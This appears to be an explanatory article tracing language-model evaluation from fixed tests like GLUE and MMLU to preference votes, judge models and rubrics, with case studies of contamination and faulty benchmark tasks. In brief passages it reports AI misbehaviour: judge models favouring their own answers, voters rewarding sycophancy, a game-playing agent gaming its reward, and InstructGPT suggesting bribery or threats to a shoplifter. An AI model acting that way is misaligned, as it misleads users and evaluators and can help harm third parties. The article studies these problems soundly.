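# From fixed academic tests to open-ended, human-driven evaluation of language models

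## What separates a fixed test from an open-ended assessment?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standardised tests given to different models, to measure how well these programs work. A benchmark consists of a collection of inputs, such as questions or requests, and a rule for scoring a model's outputs.

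For years nearly all benchmarks were fixed tests, which some researchers call static benchmarks. The makers of a fixed test choose its questions in advance and score the outputs against known answers or with an automatic check, such as running a piece of code to see if it works. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" would suit a fixed test. An open-ended task, such as "Help me write this letter", has many acceptable answers and no single reference answer. Since about 2022 a growing share of evaluation has used open-ended tasks, for which someone or something other than an answer key has to decide what counts as good.

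### Scoring against an answer key

The simplest answer key is a list of labels. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks in understanding English sentences. Eight are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, or whether one sentence implies another. The ninth requires a similarity score from 1 to 5. Teams uploaded their systems' outputs to a website, which averaged the task scores into one number and ranked the systems on a leaderboard. Four of the datasets came with private test data to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

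*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) kept a fixed answer key but covered more subjects. Its test, usually called MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered from free online material such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next fragment of text, and the evaluators count the likeliest letter as its answer, so the model doesn't write out a response. Blind guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 43.9%, and crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, but admitted that this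 involved some guesswork.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a multiple-choice test because it was simple to mark. They knew that some researchers were already arguing that the field should test generated text, but such text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric.

Some tests ask for a short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, which falls between a single letter and a page of prose. These answers are usually scored by exact match, which gives a point only if the output is the same string as the reference, often after a program has converted capitals to lowercase and removed punctuation. The rule is easy to apply, but its strictness sometimes produces unreasonable results, as when a model gets no credit for answering "about 78 °C" because the key reads "78.4".

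### Scoring by resemblance

Developers of machine translation found early that answer keys have limits. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, noted that many correct translations exist, that they differ in word choice and order, and that none of them is the gold standard. People can judge translations, but hiring them is expensive and developers need to measure quality constantly. He and his colleagues at IBM therefore developed BLEU, a metric of how closely a machine's translation resembles those of professionals.

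BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program computes the precision pₙ, the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. Repeats count only as often as they occur in a reference. Without that limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times over would get full marks for single words against "the cat is on the mat"; with it, the output gets two sevenths. Precision alone would also favour very short outputs, so a brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score when the output's length c falls below the reference length r. In the usual form:

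BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The result lies between 0 and 1. ROUGE, a related family of metrics used mostly for summaries, instead mainly measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something.

Papineni reports that BLEU correlates highly with human judgements of translation quality. Translation suits this kind of metric because the source text determines what the output must convey, which narrows the range of good wordings. Even for translation, BLEU became less reliable once systems became fluent, because a good translation could lose points merely for using different words from the reference.

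### Models that take requests

Meanwhile, changes in training widened what people could ask of a model. A model fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from books and the web, continues whatever text it receives. Given "Write a reply to my landlord", it may write more requests like it, as if completing a list. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Some developers made these pairs by attaching instructions to public datasets, and others paid people to write them.

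Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's preferences to this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out OpenAI's version in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. From about 33,000 prompts with such rankings, the developers train a reward model, a separate model that outputs a score for an answer, higher for answers that people are likely to prefer.
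3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model, on about 31,000 further prompts, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

OpenAI's contractors also sorted the prompts by type. Generation, such as writing a short story, made up 45.6% of them, while classification, the main type of task in GLUE, made up 3.5%. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out early models on OpenAI's test page, so they aren't a representative sample of how people use language models, but the gap is large enough to remain even with considerable sampling error.

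### Three choices behind every evaluation

The designer of an evaluation has to decide who writes the prompts, who or what judges the answers, and whether to score each answer on its own or compare it with other answers.

Researchers who write their own prompts can repeat the same test on new models, but the prompts reflect the researchers' own idea of what people ask for. Prompts from users avoid that problem but reflect only the users who took part.

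Without an answer key, a person or a judge model grades open-ended answers, sometimes using a rubric. A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that evaluators prompt to score or compare other models' answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. A rubric is a list of written criteria with points.

An absolute verdict is a score, such as 43.9% correct or seven points out of ten. A relative verdict is a comparison. The most common form is the preference vote, in which a person chooses between two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the added options "tie" and "both are bad". Judges who compare answers don't have to invent a scale, but the better answer may still be useless, which is why some votes include "both are bad". Many comparisons together give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. Evaluators can also use them to fit a Bradley–Terry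 model, a statistical model that assigns each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths.

| Method | Who writes the prompts | Who or what judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test (GLUE, MMLU) | Researchers, or the authors of existing exams | An answer key or automatic check | Absolute |
| Voting site (Arena) | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | Relative |
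| Judge model (MT-Bench) | Researchers, or users whose prompts researchers reuse | A language model | Either |
| Rubric | Usually experts | A person or judge model applying the experts' criteria | Absolute |
| Study of real use | People doing their own work | Results, such as time taken or errors made | Usually relative, against work without the model |

The rows describe common practices more than strict rules, and evaluators mix them freely. Whether a task is open-ended depends on the range of acceptable answers, not on whether the prompts are fixed. MT-Bench uses the same 80 conversational questions for every model, but many different answers can do well, and a judge model scores them.

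### One request, marked four ways

Suppose a tenant types, "My landlord wants 15% more rent from next month. My lease runs until June. Write a reply." The tenant doesn't mention that they like the flat or that the landlord lives downstairs. Both facts are relevant to the tenant's intent, which is what a person wants from a request, including what they leave unsaid.

A researcher has one reference reply: "My lease fixes the rent until June, so I will keep paying the current amount." Two models answer.

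- Model A: "Our agreement sets a monthly price through June, and any increase should wait until then."
- Model B: "My lease fixes the rent until June, so I will stop paying the current amount."

Word overlap scores the worse reply higher. Each reply has 15 words, as does the reference. Model A's reply shares two words with the reference, "June" and "until", and no pair of consecutive words, so p₂ is zero and so is its BLEU score. Model B's reply shares 14 of the 15 words. Its four precisions are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 8/12, and its BLEU score is 0.80. ROUGE on single words gives Model A 13% and Model B 93%. Yet Model B's reply says "stop" where it should say "keep", so it announces that the rent will not be paid. BLEU's designers meant it for averages over many sentences, and more reference replies would help Model A. Averaging evens out chance differences in wording, but it does little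 about errors that reverse a reply's meaning.

A preference vote settles the matter in seconds, since no tenant who reads both replies would send the second. If the tenant casts the vote, it can also reflect things that nobody wrote down, such as how the letter will go over with a landlord the tenant meets on the stairs. But suppose Model A is compared with a Model C, whose reply runs to four paragraphs with headings and assures the tenant that the increase is illegal and the landlord knows it. The tenant may well vote for Model C. Some leases do allow increases before they end, and if this is one of them, the vote has rewarded sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the cost of truth or of their interests. Operators of a voting site can apply style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from a vote-based ranking,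 but this doesn't correct for bad legal advice.

To use a judge model, an evaluator sends it the request, two replies and an instruction to pick the more useful one. The judge model returns a verdict, usually with reasons, at a small fraction of what a human judge costs. A capable judge model would very likely flag Model B's "stop", and it might flag Model C's claim about the law, but it has no information about the man downstairs. Its verdict may also change with the order or length of the replies. If Model C is related to the judge, the verdict may also reflect self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models.

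A rubric has to be written by someone who knows the subject. A housing adviser might give four points for citing the lease's end date, three for saying that the tenant will keep paying the current rent, two for leaving room to talk after June, and one for asking whether any clause permits an earlier increase, and take off five for threatening to withhold rent. Model A gets six out of ten and Model B gets minus one. Anyone can see how each score was reached, and the adviser has included a question about the clause that neither the tenant nor a voter is likely to have thought of. But the score leaves out anything the adviser didn't list. A cold letter could earn all ten points and still damage the tenant's relationship with the landlord for years.

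None of the four methods shows what happened to the rent. To find out, someone would have to follow the tenant and record whether they sent the letter, how much they rewrote first, and what they paid the next month. Such a study gets closest to what the tenant cared about, but it is slow. The landlord's temper will also affect the result, whichever model wrote the letter.

### From GLUE to the methods of 2026

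- 2018: Wang and colleagues release GLUE, with its nine sentence-level tasks and one average score.
- 2019: Researchers bring out SuperGLUE, a harder successor, after the best systems pass the human level on GLUE within a year. By the account of Hendrycks and colleagues, it took only about another year for models to come level with people on SuperGLUE too. This is saturation, the state of a test on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.
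- 2020: MMLU moves the fixed test from sentences to school and professional subjects.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, and evaluate it mainly by having contractors rate its answers to customers' prompts.
- 2023: Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, opens in April, and visitors begin choosing between the answers of two anonymous models. MT-Bench hands the same kind of judgement to a language model.
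- 2026: The voting site, for a time LMArena, takes the name Arena in January. By now evaluators mix the methods. They give judge models rubrics to apply, check the judges against human verdicts, and keep fixed tests for questions that have a known answer.

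## Why did fixed academic tests stop being enough?

Critics of fixed tests have four complaints. Models score near the maximum within months, questions leak into training data or are faulty, the questions don't resemble what people ask, and the scores don't measure whether an answer helps anyone. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others, and open-ended tasks don't fix all of these problems.

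### Hard tests run out fast

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents the first version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, which came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them unpublished. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. A model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. Each answer earns one point or none.

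That July, xAI's model Grok 4 scored 2%, although connection errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the record from 19% to 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had raised it to 38%. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's result, OpenAI announced a new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6% and called the test saturated.

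Part of the climb came from changes to the test, though. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and dropped 7. A flawless mathematician could have lost marks on as many as 19 problems in the old version, so the jump from 38% to 97.6% reflects both better models and corrections to the test. The errors may also have misled forecasters. In October 2025, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI guessed that all the models of the day combined would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited retries. Faulty problems probably accounted for some of that limit.

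OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions. The results so far don't suggest that this access helped its models. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. Both models are older than Astra.

Tier 4 doesn't fully meet the definition of saturation either. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2%, so the test still distinguishes between models that score below Astra, but it has almost no room to measure improvement beyond Astra.

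GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaves even less room for improvement. The six models in the same table, from three companies, all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA to represent a kind of test that no longer works, one made up of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours.

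### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model changes the code, and the evaluators run tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove the unfair ones. Three engineers checked each task independently.

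That wasn't enough. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.
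- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't ask for. One report described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only those that a strong model kept failing, which were more likely to be broken. The audit found 82 broken tasks, or 16% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because 362 tasks were not audited. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would have scored about 84%, so the test could measure little further progress.

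OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, starting with its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter in about that version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the problem report and the exact change that fixed it. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, OpenAI used a second model to check for that and reviewed the published examples by hand. These examples show that all three companies' models had seen some of the answers, but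 not how much this raised their scores.

Testing models on new questions gives a rough sense of how much contamination raises scores. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra still ranked higher on that set, but it scored only 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The new set may be harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to contamination, but the 100% score is misleading on its own.

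In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

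If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes; the engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On others, a model may have guessed the unstated requirement or remembered it. OpenAI's probes found some memorisation here, though the cases were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

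### Exam questions and everyday requests

Most people don't ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's contractors found this in 2022 when they sorted customers' prompts for the InstructGPT paper, and researchers have since studied far larger samples.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's underlying models in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million of them. Roughly 62% of the English prompts they classified were requests for help with writing, including fiction, while coding and mathematics each made up less than 7%. People who agree to this are an unrepresentative sample, and many of them had found the site through a platform for AI developers.

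*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, had a much better sample. It used models to classify about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Nearly 80% of usage was for practical guidance, finding information, or writing. About two thirds of the writing requests were to change text the user had supplied, such as by editing or translating it. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, which is too low for language models as a whole because the study left out business accounts and programmers who reach the models through other software.

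How poorly the tests match real use depends on the product. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 classified about a third of conversations with its chatbot Claude as computing and mathematics. Those users can reasonably consult a coding benchmark, but it's hard to say how useful a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is to someone who wants a cover letter made less stiff.

A test can be useful without resembling the job. Employers hire on exam results because they expect those results to predict performance at work. The mismatch between academic tests and everyday use matters only if models that do well on exams are poor at ordinary requests, and usage studies can't show whether they are.

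### The same exam score, a different assistant

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this fairly directly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, which had only been pretrained, with Vicuna, which they made by training LLaMA further on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. They ran each model on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where every question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

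| Model | Further training on conversations | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | Small selection | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | Full set | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B | Full set | 52.1% | 6.39 |

LLaMA-13B and the fully trained Vicuna-7B score almost the same on MMLU, at 47.0% and 47.1%, but Vicuna-7B scores more than three points higher on MT-Bench's 10-point scale. Someone comparing only their MMLU scores would have almost no basis for choosing between them, and might pick LLaMA-13B, which may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. MMLU doesn't require a written answer, so a model can choose the right letter and still be unable to write a usable reply.

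These results should be read with some caution, partly because the marks came from GPT-4. Its verdicts often but not always agree with people's, and it may have marked Vicuna's answers higher partly because they sound like ChatGPT's. Training on the small selection of conversations more than doubled the 7B model's mark on MT-Bench while adding about two points on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that a little training can teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, which isn't quite the same as making it more helpful. The comparison is also extreme, because companies hardly ever offer the public a base model as an assistant. Among finished assistants, the two measures moved together. GPT-4, for example, got 86.4% on MMLU and 8.99 on MT-Bench, well ahead of every model in the table. So the experiment shows that an exam score can miss helpfulness completely, but not that it usually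 does.

### What a score is supposed to stand for

Psychologists call something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct its makers say they do. Validity therefore depends on what a score is taken to show, and MMLU may have decent construct validity as a test of academic knowledge but very little as a test of whether a model makes a good assistant.

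For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions researchers dispute. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. That is a problem when scores are close, as they are on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so the 3.4 points between the best and worst of the six models come to about seven questions. Luck could account for much of that gap, but readers will still take the table as a ranking.

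The review supports all four complaints, but it doesn't argue against fixed tests as such. It recommends defining what a test is meant to measure, choosing questions that represent it, checking for contamination and reporting uncertainty. These recommendations apply equally to open-ended evaluations.

### The case for keeping them

Fixed tests have advantages that are hard to replace. They don't require recruiting judges, and two laboratories that run the same test in the same way should get about the same result. Mistakes are also easier to fix. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grading program in January 2026, it regraded the saved answers and adjusted the scores. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because it could read the tasks and tests. Auditing the votes of a thousand anonymous people would be much harder, because it is difficult to go back and ask them for their reasons.

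Testing models in the same way can be difficult, because even an objective score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments for itself. The non-profit behind the test reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that carries over more of the model's earlier reasoning.

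Developers also keep finding new things to test. Epoch AI's piece on classic benchmarks proposes giving up at least one feature of the old test design. Designers can give up easy grading, for example, or set much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, models rebuild whole programs from scratch, working alone for up to several weeks. The best model had reached 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

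Test designers can also use questions that no human has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This leaves no answer key to leak or get wrong, at least until someone publishes a solution, though the Lean version of a problem could still contain an error. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. The announcement came out in the same month that OpenAI declared Tier 4 saturated.

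One pass through such a test cost roughly $20,000, so it is no longer cheap to run, but marking it still costs almost nothing. However, Lean makes the task harder in ways that have little to do with mathematical insight. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

### Which complaints follow the move to open-ended tasks?

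Open-ended evaluation most directly addresses the complaint that fixed tests don't reflect how people use language models. If the prompts come from people who want something done, they resemble real requests, though only those of the people who took part. Open-ended evaluation also makes it possible to assess helpfulness, because someone reads the whole answer instead of checking a multiple-choice letter. But that reader may reward a pleasant manner rather than help, which is a new problem of construct validity. The Vicuna results already show signs of it.

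Open-ended evaluation reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. A model can't have memorised a question that a visitor thought up a minute ago, but MT-Bench's 80 questions have been public since 2023, and a developer could train on them as easily as on MMLU. Open-ended tasks have no answer key to get wrong, though their graders can disagree, even in mathematics. For *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Scientific American followed experts who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs by hand. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and some proofs were so close to that threshold that the final scores stayed slightly uncertain.

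Open-ended evaluations can saturate too. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in the year the test came out, which left little room for better models to score higher. Preference votes have no maximum score, but a better model can keep winning more of them only while voters can tell which answer is better. Once two models both write a letter that a tenant would happily send, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one letter gets the lease wrong.

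## Is a model good when it does what people intend?

Without an answer key, evaluators need some other idea of what makes an answer good. Most begin with the person who made the request, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People build language models to serve requests.
2. A request expresses what the person intends.
3. People can recognise an answer that meets their intent.
4. So people's judgements of answers to real requests measure how good a model is.

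Voting sites and RLHF both depend on this argument. Its three premises hold often enough to be useful, but each has exceptions, and in some of them a bad answer does real harm.

### InstructGPT, the founding case

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study put the argument into practice. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts on its users' intentions, including unspoken ones such as not wanting made-up facts.

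To judge the answers, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a screening test, in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, about nine in ten had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%).

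The test prompts came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. These customers were an unusual group too, since OpenAI had let them in from a waiting list that began with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

The contractors had to work out from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. Their instructions listed "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of helpfulness. In borderline cases, they were told to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

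The best-known result is that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might have favoured it, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

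The study's comparison of InstructGPT with models trained on academic datasets matters more for the move away from academic tests. The team trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public academic datasets with tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and the T0 version in 79%. The contractors rated both versions about as highly as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues attribute these results partly to a lack of variety in the academic datasets, and partly to the datasets' bias towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, which customers seldom asked for.

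InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same kind of prompts, and on the preferences of the same team of contractors, that OpenAI used to test it. The result shows that training on academic tasks was a poor substitute for training on customers' requests, but InstructGPT's advantage explains part of the gap.

RLHF also made the model worse at some academic tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last column shows InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to limit the drop in scores.

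| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage, word overlap) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic, word overlap) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU × 100) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation, accuracy) | 78.1% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Three of the four scores stayed below GPT-3's even with the remedy. Those three depend on word overlap with a reference, so differences in wording may explain some of the loss. Still, the score on DROP fell by almost half. A model can get much better at what customers ask for now and still get worse at tasks they may need later.

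### What has changed since 2022

Beating a base model like GPT-3 no longer proves much. The harder job is to tell good assistants apart.

People also read a smaller share of the answers that models learn from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have moved from human verdicts on individual answers to tools that can score any number of them. For mathematics and code, a program checks the result. For tasks without an exact answer, developers use reward models, rubrics and judge models, but the survey notes that their scores remain proxies for the intended goal. People's intentions still shape models through the choice of goals, starting data and safety limits, and through independent audits. But there are more steps between what a person wants and how a model is scored than there were in 2022, and each step can introduce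 errors.

### Serving requests is only part of the job

InstructGPT usually followed instructions. When OpenAI's team asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee, which meets the asker's intent rather well. OpenAI left the question of refusals to later work, and developers have since trained assistants to turn down many such requests. Most people would call a model better for refusing to help a thief, even though refusing meets the user's intent less well.

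Even a harmless request can involve several people with different aims. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business customer that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what the users want. Some answers are also good or bad regardless of what anyone intended. For example, a proof can be faulty even if the mathematician who asked for it is happy with it.

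Describing models as products built to serve requests is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't settle what makes a model good.

### One request, four things to want

Suppose someone writes, "Give me a six-week marathon plan with a run every day. My knee hurts a bit but ignore that." They currently run about ten kilometres a week. At least four different things could count as what this person wants:

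- **The literal instruction** is a plan that covers six weeks and has seven runs in each.
- **The intended goal** is to finish the race. A plan with rest days would probably serve it better, although it breaks the instruction.
- **The considered preference** is what the runner would choose after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Told how risky so short a build-up is, they might decide to enter the half marathon instead.
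- **The runner's interests** are what would be good for them, whether or not they want it. They may need to have the knee examined, and they may go on not wanting to after hearing every argument for it.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws similar distinctions in a longer list, which ends with moral values and so brings in people other than the one asking. His example of literalism is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect them and never finished the race.

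Judging a model by people's intentions instead of their literal instructions avoids Midas's problem but leaves others. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be adaptive, meaning people learn to want what they think they can get. For example, a runner who has never been able to afford a coach may not think to want one.

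Different evaluation methods measure different items on the list. A program can check whether a plan follows the literal instruction by counting the runs in each week. OpenAI's contractors were trying to guess the goal. A preference vote records which plan the runner likes better on a first reading, which isn't quite any of the four, though it will often agree with the goal. A vote shows the runner's considered preference only if one of the answers supplies the missing facts and the runner stops to think about them.

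### Can people tell when an answer meets their intent?

The person who asked usually knows the goal best but may not be able to judge the answer. Our runner can see that a plan is clear and encouraging, but not whether it will injure them. An outside expert can assess the plan but has to guess at the goal. In the InstructGPT study, the judges were contractors, who were not the customers and, for most subjects, not experts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what a user intended. The contractors marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure leaves out the prompts they confidently misread.

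They also disagreed about which answer was better. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other at the same rate. OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data couldn't show which answers divided people.

Judges' ratings also depend on the instructions they receive. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The team suspected that this hedging came from its instructions to contractors, which had encouraged them to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

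People can judge fairly well if a model did what they intended when they know what they want and can see whether they got it, as with a shorter paragraph or a friendlier email. They do worse when the answer contains claims they can't check, and studies have found that people who vote on model answers miss errors and reward flattery.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

One response is to have judges look for more than satisfaction. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these three words because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system. In their account, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless the task is harmful. It may also question the request,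 for example by suggesting a different approach when a user asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming.

Honesty is a reason for the assistant to tell the runner about the risk, even though the runner told it to ignore the knee, and harmlessness is a reason to refuse the shoplifter. Both reasons apply whether or not the person asking is pleased with the response.

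Askell and colleagues admit that the criteria are ambiguous and that the best behaviour will be a compromise between them. OpenAI set different priorities for training InstructGPT and for evaluating it. The contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data, but in the final evaluation they were to put truth and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

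Honesty is also hard to observe. Testing it requires comparing a model's output with what the model believes. The team had no way to find that out, so it measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether statements about the world are correct. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the three-part formula a pragmatic definition. They worry that their training might align a model only on the surface and leave harmful tendencies that appear in subtler situations. Judges who read one answer at a time would have trouble noticing these tendencies.

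### The philosophical case against preferences

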